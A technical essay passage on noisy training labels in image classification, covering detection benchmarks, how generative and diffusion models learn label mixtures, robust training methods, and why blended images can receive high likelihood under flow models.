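In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared many scores for finding wrong labels in training data. Their models were trained on the same faulty labels they were meant to detect, which adds the risk of memorising the errors. For each dataset, the researchers flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the share of wrong labels that each method missed. Each missed error therefore means one false alarm, so a method that misses 10% of the errors has 90% precision.

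The most reliable score overall was the logit margin, computed from class probabilities averaged over all training epochs (passes through the data). Logits are the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. The margin is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the given label, so a large positive value means the model scores another class much higher. The cross-entropy, −log p(y|x) for the given label y, is a more familiar alternative.

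The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that three of the scores missed. In the "random" rows, a wrong label could be any other class, while in the "paired" rows, images from each class could be mislabelled as only one other class. The last three datasets contain real labelling errors, and CIFAR-10N is CIFAR-10 relabelled by human annotators.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Cross-entropy, last epoch | Cross-entropy, averaged probabilities | Logit margin, averaged probabilities |
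|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% random | 9.0% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% paired | 13.3% | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% paired | 49.3% | 41.4% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% | 33.9% | 25.2% | 23.4% |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3% | 31.6% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8% | 33.1% | 35.1% |

Averaging over epochs helped in every row, and the margin did better than the cross-entropy in every row but the last. Its advantage was largest for paired errors. The cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the given label, so it doesn't show whether the remaining probability is spread over many classes or concentrated in one. If the given label has a probability of 0.2, the other nine classes might have about 0.09 each, or one of them might have nearly 0.8. The cross-entropy is the same in both cases, but the margin is negative in the first and positive in the second.

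Confident learning usually did worse than the logit margin from a single epoch. Cross-validation, which predicts each example's label with a model that was not trained on it, did not consistently help either, although it requires training several models.

The best score had a precision of about 77% on CIFAR-10N, far above the 20% that Northcutt and colleagues obtained on the CIFAR-10 test set. The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because wrong labels were much more common in CIFAR-10N. A detector with the same error rates produces a larger share of false alarms when fewer labels are wrong.

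The scores in the benchmark all depend on the given label and the outputs of a trained classifier, and none uses the density of the input. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy or the logit margin. If a generative classifier supplied log p(x,y) as its logits, every logit would include the same log p(x) term, which would cancel. However, Pickler and colleagues left out methods that rely on separate pretrained models or feature extractors, including some that use diffusion models. Their results therefore show that good detection doesn't require density, but they don't rule out that density could help.

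A more recent method, from *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), uses class densities of a network's features rather than of pixels. It takes the features from just before the final layer of an ordinary discriminative network, trained on medical images with two classes, and reduces them to a few dimensions. It then fits one Gaussian to each class, using a procedure that limits the influence of outliers, and flags a label if the features are more than twice as likely under the other class. This compares two labels on the same image, so any variation that affects both densities equally cancels, as it does in the posterior.

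Chaudhry and colleagues randomly changed 5% of the labels in PneumoniaMNIST, a chest X-ray dataset. Their method found 84.7% of the wrong labels, compared with 42.3% for confident learning, and wrongly flagged only about 1% of the correct ones. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of threshold, because confident learning often ranked the examples about equally well but flagged too few of them. The advantage also shrank when the networks had not been pretrained on a large image collection, probably because their features fitted the Gaussian assumption less well. On BreastMNIST, which has only 546 training images, the method found just 7.4% of the wrong labels, and confident learning found none.

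## What a model learns when its training labels are wrong

A generative classifier that perfectly fits data with wrong labels learns a mixture of the true classes. If the errors are random, the classifier still ranks the classes correctly, but it can no longer be very confident about any of them. This makes further wrong labels harder to detect.

### The likelihood target under random errors

Suppose that there are C equally common classes and that each training label is wrong with probability η. Under symmetric noise, the simplest case, a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other C − 1 classes, whatever the image looks like. A share 1 − η of the images labelled "cat" then really are cats, and each other class contributes a share η/(C − 1). The density of images with the label k is therefore

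p̃_k(x) = (1 − η) p_k(x) + η/(C − 1) × (sum of p_j(x) over all other classes j),

where p_k is the true density of class k. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(data‖model), and here the data include the wrong labels. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training therefore finds the mixture p̃_k instead of p_k.

The difference between two of these mixtures has a simple form:

p̃_k(x) − p̃_j(x) = (1 − ηC/(C − 1)) × (p_k(x) − p_j(x)).

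The first factor is positive as long as η is below (C − 1)/C, so the class with the highest true density also has the highest mixture density. For ten classes, the limit is 90%, where the correct label is only as common as each wrong one. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, derive the same limit by finding when the observed label carries no information about the true one.

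Although the order survives, the ratio between the densities has a ceiling. It is largest for an image that could only belong to class k. Such an image has a density of (1 − η) p_k(x) under its own label and η/(C − 1) × p_k(x) under any other, so the ratio is at most

(1 − η)(C − 1)/η.

If 10% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly across ten classes, a perfect fit gives odds of at most 81 to 1 for one class over another, or 4.4 nats (6.3 bits), and the posterior of the best class cannot exceed 90%. With two classes, the limit on the odds is lower. In the survey of stars and galaxies, an object of width 0 was a star at odds of about 3,000 to 1. If 10% of the training labels had been wrong, a perfect fit would have given odds of only 9 to 1.

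The table shows the limits for ten classes. The last column gives the most bits that the label can save in describing an image, which was 3.32 with correct labels.

| Wrong labels | Highest likelihood ratio | Highest posterior | Most the label can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 to 1 | 90% | 2.54 bits |
| 40% | 13.5 to 1 | 60% | 1.08 bits |
| 50% | 9 to 1 | 50% | 0.74 bits |
| 80% | 2.25 to 1 | 20% | 0.06 bits |
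| 90% | 1 to 1 | 10% | 0 bits |

The ceiling matters when a model has to find errors in the same labels it was trained on. For example, the true odds against an image's label might be 100 to 1 for one image and a million to 1 for another. The first may be unusual but correctly labelled, while the second is almost certainly mislabelled. A perfect model of the clean data gives odds that differ by a factor of 10,000. A perfect model of the data with 10% noise gives odds of about 45 to 1 and 81 to 1, which differ by less than a factor of two, so a small estimation error can reverse their order. In the joint likelihood, a signal of at most 6.3 bits is even harder to detect against the variation between images, earlier estimated at roughly 1,800 bits.

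Label noise doesn't change the input density p(x), since the average of the mixtures over all labels equals the average of the true class densities. A check for unusual images based on p(x) should therefore perform the same as it would with clean labels.

### Errors that depend on the class or the image

Real labelling errors often involve some classes more than others. Suppose every error turns class k into class k + 1, and the last class into the first. An image that clearly belongs to class k then has a likelihood ratio of (1 − η)/η between its own label and the next one, however many classes there are. At 10% noise, this ratio is 9 to 1 instead of 81 to 1, and the next label becomes the more likely one above 50% noise instead of 90%. The ratio to the remaining classes is unbounded, because images of class k never receive those labels.

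Peng and Jin trained ResNet-18, a standard discriminative network, on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of noise. With a third of the labels wrong, its accuracy was 88.0% when the errors always named the next class and 89.2% when they were symmetric. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy fell to 40.7% for next-class errors and 85.4% for symmetric ones. Peng and Jin attribute the collapse under next-class errors to the direction of the training updates, which largely cancel for random errors but add up for consistent ones. That may be part of the reason, but the mixture explains why the collapse came at 50% and not earlier, because at that point the correct label and the next one are equally common and the data provide no basis for preferring either.

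One-way labelling errors can favour a generative classifier over a discriminative one. Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common, that 55% of cats are labelled "dog", and that no dogs are labelled "cat". A discriminative classifier learns that a typical cat is more likely to be labelled "dog" than "cat". A generative classifier instead models the images under each label. Every image labelled "cat" is a cat, while only about a third of the images labelled "dog" are cats, so a clear cat has a density 2.8 times as high under "cat" as under "dog". With equal priors, the generative classifier therefore classifies it correctly.

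Errors that depend on the image are harder to handle, because the mixture no longer has fixed weights. Suppose labellers mislabel only 10% of cats, but these are all the cats of one breed, which they always label as dogs. A model that fits the labels perfectly will classify every cat of that breed as a dog, and more data with the same errors would not help.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, created errors of this sort by training three networks on 5% of CIFAR-10 and using their predictions as labels for the rest. These labels were correct 68%, 66% and 62% of the time. A new network trained on each set reached accuracies of 67.2%, 68.8% and 62.3%, close to those of the labels, because it learned the other classifier's mistakes. The same type of network could largely average out random errors, reaching 72.3% with 40%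 symmetric noise, when only 60% of the labels were correct.

### Generated images and classification under the same noise

Peng and Jin compared how symmetric noise affects discriminative networks and diffusion models that generate images of a requested class. They increased the amount of training along with the noise, so every model saw the same number of correctly labelled examples. They also introduced the errors during training, so an image could appear with its correct label at one time and a wrong label at another.

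Peng and Jin tested a diffusion model by requesting images of randomly chosen classes and checking whether a ResNet-18 trained on clean labels recognised the requested class. When 50% of the training labels were wrong, the share of images recognised as the requested class fell from 94.1% to 40.6% on CIFAR-10. The accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on equally noisy labels fell only from 95.3% to 85.4%. They conclude that wrong labels degrade class-conditional diffusion models catastrophically and classifiers moderately.

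However, the same mixture affects the two measures differently. A classifier that has learned the noisy posterior perfectly assigns 50% probability to the correct class and about 5.6% to each of the others. It still picks the correct class, so its accuracy need not fall. A diffusion model that has learned the noisy densities perfectly has to reproduce their proportions, so half of its "cats" should be other animals or vehicles, as half of the training images labelled "cat" were.

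The agreement to expect from such a model is easy to estimate. If A is the agreement after training on clean labels, and the checking network spreads its mistakes evenly, the expected agreement is

(1 − η)A + η(1 − A)/(C − 1).

The second term covers images of the wrong class that the network misclassifies as the requested one. The table compares this prediction with the results of Peng and Jin.

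| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, predicted | CIFAR-10, observed | CIFAR-100, predicted | CIFAR-100, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.1% | – | 65.2% |
| 9% | 85.6% | 84.2% | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| 23% | 72.5% | 69.9% | 50.3% | 38.9% |
| 33% | 62.9% | 57.9% | 43.6% | 30.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 40.6% | 32.8% | 17.0% |

At 50% noise, faithful learning accounts for about 47 of the 53 points the diffusion models lost on CIFAR-10 and about 32 of the 48 they lost on CIFAR-100, leaving shortfalls of about 7 and 16 points. Faithful learning would have preserved the discriminative networks' accuracy, but they lost 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it gives little reason to think that the diffusion models learned from noisy labels much less successfully than the discriminative networks did.

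On CIFAR-10, the diffusion model behaved as if 57% of its labels had been wrong instead of 50%, and on CIFAR-100 as if 74% had been. One plausible reason for this remaining gap is that the models made too little use of the label. At 50% noise, the label can save only 0.74 bits per image on CIFAR-10, so the training signal that separates the classes is even weaker than usual. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and its model had trouble matching the requested class even without label noise.

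Poor image quality is a less likely cause. Peng and Jin measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means a closer match. At 50% noise, FID rose only from 3.49 to 3.62 on CIFAR-10 and from 5.38 to 6.28 on CIFAR-100. The models still produced the right overall range of images, as expected if label noise leaves p(x) unchanged, but often under the wrong label. However, FID compares whole sets of images, so it might miss a few that fall between classes.

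With enough data, a discriminative network can lose almost no accuracy when many of its training labels are wrong. Peng and Jin trained a larger network on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, with half of the labels wrong. With the same amount of training, it reached 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for clean labels. With twice as much training, it reached 74.8%. On a 100-class subset, the same noise reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 45.9%, even with the extra training.

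### A generative classifier on a discriminative network's features

Well before these experiments, Lee and colleagues used a generative classifier to reduce the damage from noisy labels. They trained an ordinary discriminative network on the noisy data and kept the features from just before its final layer. Then, without retraining the network, they replaced the final layer with one Gaussian per class, all with the same covariance matrix, and classified by Bayes' rule.

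The mixture formula suggests why even a simple fit of these Gaussians can help. Under symmetric noise, the average feature vector of each labelled class moves towards the centre of all the classes by the same proportion, but its direction from the centre does not change. With 40% noise and ten classes, each average keeps 56% of its original distance from the centre. A model with so few parameters also cannot memorise individual wrong labels, unlike a network trained to predict every given label.

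Lee and colleagues improved the fit by leaving out probable errors. An image of a frog labelled "bird" often has features unlike those of real birds, so it lies outside the main cluster for its label. For each class, their method looks for the most compact group containing slightly more than half of the examples:

1. Choose a random group of the required size and compute its mean and covariance.
2. Measure the distance of every example in the class from that mean, scaled by the covariance.
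3. Replace the group with the examples that lie closest, then compute the mean and covariance again.

The experiments used two rounds of this procedure because further rounds made little difference. The final version also averaged the predictions of classifiers fitted to several layers of the network. The table shows the accuracy of a DenseNet, a type of image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with symmetric label noise.

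| Final classifier | Clean labels | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original final layer | 94.1% | 72.3% | 55.4% |
| Gaussians fitted to all examples | 94.2% | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Gaussians fitted to the compact groups | 94.2% | 80.3% | 67.7% |
| Compact groups, several layers | 94.2% | 81.8% | 75.5% |

The gain was much smaller, only one or two points of accuracy, when weak networks produced the labels. Examples that one network consistently mislabels may form compact groups of their own, so their position doesn't show that their labels are wrong. The method can also reduce accuracy when the labels are clean, as it did on CIFAR-100, where the DenseNet fell from 75.7% to 72.7%.

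These results show that modelling class densities can make a classifier more robust to wrong labels. They may not extend to a likelihood model of pixels, because the discriminative network had already removed most of the detail unrelated to the class. The detector that Chaudhry and colleagues use to find wrong labels in medical images also relies on such detail being removed first.

### Giving less weight to labels that fit badly

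If a model already distinguishes the classes to some extent, it can help to correct the labels while training continues. Kurucu, Englesson and Azizpour (2026), in *Robust Flow Matching under Target Corruption and Label Noise*, apply this idea to flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes an image x₁ with random noise x₀ to form

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁,

where t lies between 0 and 1. The network receives x_t, t and the label, and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the image. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. A wrong label changes neither x_t nor the correct direction. It only makes the network adjust its prediction for the wrong class.

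The correction works as follows:

1. Train normally for the first quarter of the training run.
2. For each training image, compute the squared error under its given label and under every other label, with the same noise sample and a fixed set of times t.
3. Subtract the lowest error under any other label from the error under the given label, and average the result over the times. A positive score means that another class fits better.
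4. Convert the score s into a weight of 1/(1 + e^(s/τ)), where τ controls how sharply the weight changes around zero.
5. Continue training with each image's loss multiplied by its weight, and compute the weights again halfway through.

The comparison in the third step removes much of the variation between images, just as the posterior does.

With 40% symmetric label noise on CIFAR-10, Kurucu and colleagues' correction raised a classifier-based score of class alignment from 0.547 to 0.894, compared with 0.938 for clean labels. The uncorrected score is close to the 57% agreement that the mixture formula predicts. If the score measures the same kind of agreement, label noise does not inevitably produce a shortfall as large as the one in Peng and Jin's diffusion models.

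The best τ depends on whether class alignment or FID matters more. A score of 0.005 gives a weight of 0.007 when τ is 0.001 and 0.38 when τ is 0.01, so the smaller value almost removes suspicious examples, while the larger one keeps much of their influence. At 40% symmetric noise, the smaller value gave much better class alignment but worsened FID from 3.19 to 4.79. With the larger value, FID was 3.13, but the alignment score rose only to 0.624. A small τ probably also discards some unusual images with correct labels.

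The method also helped with natural label errors. On 50 classes from WebVision, a collection of web images with unreliable labels, the alignment score rose from 0.346 to 0.541. The method needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because it tries every label on every image. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, training took nearly one and a half times as long.

### Treating the true label as unknown

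Reweighting discards most of what a mislabelled image could teach the model about its real class. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *DELTA*, instead let each image train every class it might belong to. A diffusion model learns the gradient of the log-density of noised images, known as the score. Differentiating the logarithm of the mixture formula gives

score for the given label = sum over classes y of p(y | noised image, given label) × score for class y.

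We fit the left-hand side to the noisy data, and the clean class scores that the model should learn are on the right.

At each training step, a slowly updated copy of the model estimates the probability of each true class by comparing how well it denoises the image under each one. The method combines the model's predictions for all classes, weighted by these probabilities, and trains the combined prediction on the usual denoising target. If a frog is labelled "bird" but the copy assigns a high probability to "frog", the image mainly trains the frog class. If the probability is spread over several classes, the update is too. A separate classification term trains the class probabilities, with a correction that discourages the model from memorising wrong labels.

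Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the clean class scores if the estimated probabilities are correct. In practice these estimates come from the model being trained, so the proof doesn't guarantee success when the model starts with poor estimates. The proof also assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class, which excludes mistakes caused by how an image looks.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. They measured class-wise FID, which compares generated and real images separately for each class, so it rises when images appear under the wrong label. The method reduced it from 29.8 to 13.9, compared with 9.8 for clean labels.

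When used as a classifier, the diffusion model reached 88.6% accuracy. A discriminative network of about the same size reached 67.2% with ordinary training and at most 86.5% with methods designed for noisy labels. Even without the weighted combination of class predictions, the diffusion model reached 80.2%, although its class-wise FID was poor. This supports the view that a model can generate many images of the wrong class and still rank the classes fairly well. But this version kept the classification term, so the result doesn't show what likelihood training alone would achieve.

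A third method replaces the given labels with estimates that improve during training. In *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025) give every image the same blank label, then update each label with a running average of the model's predictions. They stop the updates early, before the model starts memorising the wrong labels. At 40% symmetric noise, this alone worsened class-wise FID from 30.5 to 37.1. Adding random noise to the estimated labels during training reduced it to 10.6, close to the 10.2 they obtained with clean labels. Wu and colleagues obtained 17.9 with what appears to be the same method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

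At 80% noise, Chen and colleagues reduced class-wise FID only from 79.4 to 68.4. At that noise level, the correct label is still more than twice as common as any particular wrong label, but the labels provide at most 0.06 bits of information per image.

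## Why a blend of two images can be more likely than either

Averaging two photographs cancels some of their random detail, which can raise the likelihood by more than moving away from either class lowers it. On CIFAR-10, the flow that Fetaya and colleagues trained gave blends of two images from different classes a slightly higher average likelihood than the images themselves. On MNIST, the blends were much less likely than the digits. A calculation with two Gaussians shows that a model can fit its data perfectly and classify accurately while still giving blends a very high likelihood.

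### Blends on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Fetaya and colleagues ran the experiment to explain why an attack that searches between two real images always evaded their detector on CIFAR-10 and never did on MNIST. If each class had its own region of high density, with low density between the regions, the detector would flag an image partway between two classes.

To look for such a gap, they paired real images from different classes. They used only pairs in which the flow classified both images correctly and both passed the detection threshold (1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10). They then blended the two images pixel by pixel in varying proportions and computed the likelihood and class probabilities of the blends.

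On MNIST, with 1,487 pairs, the average likelihood fell as the blend moved away from either digit. The probabilities of both original classes also dropped quickly, so the flow correctly became less confident. Fetaya and colleagues then checked 100 blends between the two images in each pair. Every blend passed as a real image in only 0.5% of pairs, or about seven.

Across 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the original images, and every blend passed. The class probabilities shifted smoothly from one class to the other. Fetaya and colleagues conclude that the flow "mashes" the classes together, because an image can move from one class's Gaussian to another's without crossing a region of low likelihood.

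Only 78.6% of real CIFAR-10 test images pass the same threshold, but this comparison exaggerates how easily blends pass, because every pair was made from two images that had passed. If the likelihoods follow the normal distribution assumed earlier for the reweighted flow, the images that pass average about 3.3 bits per dimension. The log-likelihood could therefore fall by about 2,100 bits along a typical path before the detector rejected a blend.

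The threshold was still strict enough to reveal a gap. By the same estimate, about 150 of the 2,358 endpoints were within 0.1 bits per dimension of it, so even a small dip in likelihood beside one of these images would have crossed it, but none did.

### Two Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose an image has d values and there are two equally common classes. Each class follows a Gaussian with identity covariance, and the two centres are a distance D apart. An image is therefore the centre of its class plus independent noise with variance 1 in every dimension. Suppose also that the model matches this distribution exactly, so that poor training or a poor fit cannot explain any failure.

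Most images lie far from the centre of their own class. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of d noise values. Each square averages 1, so the sum is about d. For d = 3,072, the distance is about 55.

Now average one image from each class. Without the noise, the result would lie halfway between the centres, at a distance of D/2 from both. The noise is the average of two independent values in each dimension, so its variance is only ½. The squared distance from either centre is therefore D²/4 + d/2 on average. Since the log-density of a Gaussian falls by half the squared distance from its centre,

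log-density of the midpoint − log-density of a real image = d/4 − D²/8, on average.

Here d/4 is the gain from halving the noise variance, and D²/8 is the loss from moving away from the class. These are densities under a single class, but using p(x) instead changes the result by at most log 2, or 0.7 nats. The midpoint is less likely than the real images only if D² exceeds 2d, which for d = 3,072 means D must be above about 78.

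Accurate classification requires far less separation. The best classifier picks the nearest centre, and it makes a mistake only if noise along the line between the centres moves an image more than D/2 towards the wrong one. At D = 8, that distance is four standard deviations, so the classifier gets about one image in 30,000 wrong. The midpoint then gains 768 nats from its smaller noise and loses 8 from lying halfway between the centres, which makes it 760 nats, or 0.36 bits per dimension, more likely than a real image.

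When D = 8, blending an image from one class with an image from the other raises the average log-likelihood under the first image's class until the second image makes up 49.5% of the blend. Classification still works because the likelihood under the second image's class starts lower and rises faster. Fetaya and colleagues had expected the likelihood under each class to fall towards the boundary, as it does, by 8 nats, along the line between the two class centres.

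The classifier can also be very confident about a blend. At a point a fraction α of the way from one centre to the other, the log-odds in favour of the first centre's class are D²(½ − α). For a 60/40 blend of the two centres at D = 8, α is 0.4 and the log-odds are 64 × 0.1 = 6.4, which gives the nearer class a probability of 99.8%.

Blends of actual images still contain some noise, so their log-odds vary. For 60/40 blends, the log-odds average 6.4 with a standard deviation of 5.8, and the classifier assigns about 13% of the blends to the class that contributed less. For 50/50 blends, the log-odds average zero, but the classifier gives about 70% of them a probability above 90% for one class or the other.

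An average over many pairs can therefore change smoothly even if the model is confident about most individual blends. This may be why Fetaya and colleagues report a smooth transition on CIFAR-10 but also say their model classifies ambiguous blends with high confidence.

A flow learns where to place each class in latent space, so D depends on training as well as on the data. But training does little to push the centres as far apart as 78. At D = 8, the Gaussians hardly overlap, so the flow has already gained nearly all of the log C nats that the label can add to the log-likelihood. Moving the centres further apart barely improves the likelihood or the classification loss.

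### Limits of the Gaussian model

The calculation also holds when the classes share a covariance matrix other than the identity. A linear change of variables turns that matrix into the identity and keeps the midpoint halfway between the two images. D is then the distance between the centres relative to the noise. For the same reason, the calculation holds for any flow whose network is linear.

Real flows are nonlinear, so the latent position of a blended image is generally not the blend of the two latent positions, and the determinant term changes along the path between the images. Either effect can raise or lower the density, so the calculation cannot predict the result for a particular flow.

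Blending latent positions instead of pixels avoids the first complication. *TzK* (2019), a paper on conditional flows, points out that under a Gaussian prior such a blend should be at least as dense as one of its two endpoints, and possibly denser than both. When the researchers converted blends back into images with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, some of the images were unnaturally dark and did not look like CIFAR-10 images. High density in latent space therefore does not guarantee a realistic image, although the image's own density also depends on the determinant.

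The Gaussian model clearly fails for MNIST. With Gaussian noise, mixing in a small fraction α of another image raises the log-density by roughly αd, however far apart the classes are, so the likelihood always rises at first, even if it falls later. But on MNIST, Fetaya and colleagues saw it fall as the blend moved away from either digit.

A likely reason is that handwritten digits contain little random detail for blending to cancel. Most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so blending two digits creates large grey areas that real digits rarely have.

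Photographs have much more variable textures and backgrounds. Averaging two unrelated photographs reduces the standard deviation of their pixel values by about 29%, which lowers the contrast. Serrà and colleagues found that flows assign much higher likelihoods to simple images, so the lower contrast may explain the slight rise in likelihood on CIFAR-10. When Fetaya and colleagues placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, they also found that blends were more likely than the originals, so easily recognisable classes do not prevent the effect.

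The predicted rise of 0.36 bits per dimension is probably too large for real photographs, since Fetaya and colleagues describe the increase on CIFAR-10 as small. A double exposure contains the edges of both images, which should lower its likelihood under a good image model. The Gaussian calculation does not account for this effect.

### Mode covering, probability and density

Fetaya and colleagues suspect that the likelihood objective causes poor outlier detection because it is "mode-covering", which means it penalises a model far more for leaving out real data than for covering the space between real examples.

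Suppose a perfect model moves a fraction ε of its probability onto blends, which multiplies its density on real images by 1 − ε. The average NLL of the training images then rises by −log(1 − ε), which is about ε nats when ε is small. Moving 1% of the probability raises the average by 0.01 nats per image, and moving half of it raises the average by 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

The objective therefore does little to stop the model from assigning probability to blends. But a detector uses an image's density. A region's probability is its density multiplied by its volume, so a region with a small enough volume can have a high density and contain almost no probability.

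At D = 8, the midpoint in the Gaussian model has a density about 10³³⁰ times that of a typical image. But a ball around a class centre that reaches the midpoint has about 10⁴⁵⁵ times less volume than one that reaches a typical image, so the chance that a random image from the model lies as close to its centre as the midpoint does is below 10⁻¹²⁰. A model can therefore give blends a very high density and almost never generate anything like them, so realistic samples are not evidence that a density detector will reject blends.

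Conversely, if the blends fill a much larger volume than the real images, a model can put half of its probability on them and still give each blend a low density.

Suppose instead that the real images and the blends fill equal volumes, and that the model spreads its probability evenly within each set. If it puts one millionth of its probability on the blends, its density is about a million times lower there than on the real images, a difference of 20 bits. A detector cannot use this difference when the log-likelihoods of real images vary by roughly 1,800 bits.

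To make the blends 1,800 bits less dense, the model would have to reduce their total probability from one millionth by a factor of about 10⁵⁴². This would improve the training objective by only a millionth of a nat per image. Maximum likelihood can distinguish a model that often generates blends from one that rarely does, but it provides almost no signal at the much smaller probabilities that matter for detection.

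Reversing the KL divergence would only partly solve this problem. In KL(model‖data), the penalty for blends is the probability the model gives them multiplied by how much its log-density there exceeds the true one. If the excess is 1,800 bits, putting 1% of the probability on blends adds about 18 bits to the loss, which is enough to affect training, but putting one millionth there adds only about 0.002 bits.

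The Gaussian model matches its data exactly, so it has no excess probability between the classes, but it still assigns blends a higher density than real images. Mode covering therefore explains why training allows a high density on blends, but not why the density is high.

Maximum-likelihood training doesn't always produce likely blends either. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with a diffusion-type model, also trained to maximise likelihood, and found that blends were less likely than real images.

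### Images that people label differently

A naturally ambiguous photograph should have a divided posterior and, unlike a double exposure, an ordinary density. In the Gaussian model, the noise in such an image happens to move it halfway towards the other centre. The table compares it with a typical image and a 50/50 blend, for d = 3,072 and D = 8.

| Input | Squared distance from the nearer centre | Log-density compared with a typical image | Posterior |
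|---|---|---|---|
| Typical image | about 3,072 | 0 | Almost certain |
| Naturally ambiguous image | about 3,087 | −7.5 nats | 50% for each class |
| 50/50 blend of two images | about 1,550 | +760 nats | Usually above 90% for one class |

The ambiguous image is unusual only in its position along the line between the centres and has the normal amount of noise in the other 3,071 dimensions. The log-density of real images has a standard deviation of 39 nats, so a difference of 7.5 nats is well within the normal variation, and the ambiguity can be seen only in the posterior.

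For a real photograph, the model needs to be extremely precise to get this posterior right. When only two classes are plausible, their log-likelihoods must be within 3.2 bits of each other for both to have a probability of at least 10%. The reweighted flow of Fetaya and colleagues needs about 10,900 bits to describe a CIFAR-10 image, and an error of 10 bits in the difference between the classes would turn an even split into odds of about 1,000 to 1. This precision barely improves the likelihood objective, so a model trained on it may be overconfident about naturally ambiguous images too.

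#### Ambiguous digits

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) created Ambiguous-MNIST, a dataset of digits that each have several plausible labels. They added these digits to MNIST and trained a discriminative network on the combined data. Then they fitted one Gaussian per class to the network's features and used the resulting density to look for unusual inputs.

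The densities of the ambiguous and clear digits overlapped, but the entropy of the network's class probabilities separated them well. (Entropy is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes.) Pictures of clothing, which did not belong to the dataset, had clearly lower density, but their entropy could take almost any value. These results support using the class probabilities to find ambiguous inputs and the density to find inputs from outside the dataset.

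Mukhoti and colleagues also showed that confusing the two can lower a network's accuracy. They started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly chose five more to label from a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When they chose the digits with the lowest feature density, the network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. When they chose those with the highest entropy, accuracy never exceeded about 50%, presumably because many of the chosen digits were ambiguous and the network learned little from their labels.

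The separation between clothing and digits depended on the network. Mukhoti and colleagues used spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input, and an architecture whose layers pass on their input along with their output. In two older architectures without these features, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped.

Their density model is unsuitable for finding the ambiguity itself. In a synthetic example with three classes and 4% label noise, they fitted one Gaussian per class by joint likelihood, and the model showed no uncertainty about a point whose label was uncertain because of the noise.

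The same thing happens with two classes whose centres are 8 apart. If 4% of the labels are wrong, the correct odds at the centre of a class are 24 to 1. A single Gaussian per class cannot represent the mixture that the wrong labels create. Maximum-likelihood fitting shifts each Gaussian slightly and widens it, which gives odds of about 5,000 to 1. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore take the class probabilities from the discriminative network and use the Gaussians only for density.

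#### Human disagreement on CIFAR-10

For photographs, the best-known source of natural ambiguity is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It contains more than 500,000 human judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, so researchers can compare a model's posterior with how people's labels were distributed.

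Singh and Pakrashi (2026) report in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* that people disagreed about 64.4% of these images. This figure greatly overstates how many are ambiguous, because a single dissenting vote out of 51 counts as disagreement. Even if no image were ambiguous, an independent 2% chance of error on each vote would give about 64% of the images at least one wrong vote.

Disagreement was also low on average. The average entropy was 0.075 on a scale from 0 (unanimous votes) to 1 (an even split across all ten classes), roughly what two dissenting votes for the same label would produce. Some of the disagreement is clearly real, however, because the dissenting votes were often for similar animals, such as dog instead of cat or horse instead of deer.

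Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight discriminative networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and compared the networks' uncertainty with the human votes. The rank correlation was only 0.24 to 0.35. All eight networks chose the same class for 93% of the images where people were unanimous, but also for 78% of those where people disagreed. Occasional slips by the human voters probably lower the correlation, since no model could predict them from the image.

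The correlation was higher, at 0.41 to 0.55, on FER+, a set of face images that people labelled by emotion. Singh and Pakrashi note that the training labels for FER+ were majority votes, while those for CIFAR-10 were not. But people also disagreed much more about the faces, with an average entropy of 0.247, so the networks had more real ambiguity to detect. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

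#### A partly generative model on the same images

None of the eight networks was generative. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) come closer by testing joint energy-based models on CIFAR-10H. Such a model outputs one logit per class, like an ordinary classifier, but each logit represents log p(x,y) up to the same unknown constant. The logits therefore determine the posterior exactly and log p(x) up to that constant.

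This allows training the same network on any mixture of the two tasks. Chang Ortega and colleagues weighted the input term by α and the label term by 1 − α, after rescaling the input term so that both produced parameter updates of similar size. They trained models with 11 values of α on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, then measured the cross-entropy between the human votes and each model's posterior. The closest match was at α = 0.8, where the input term has four times the influence of the label term.

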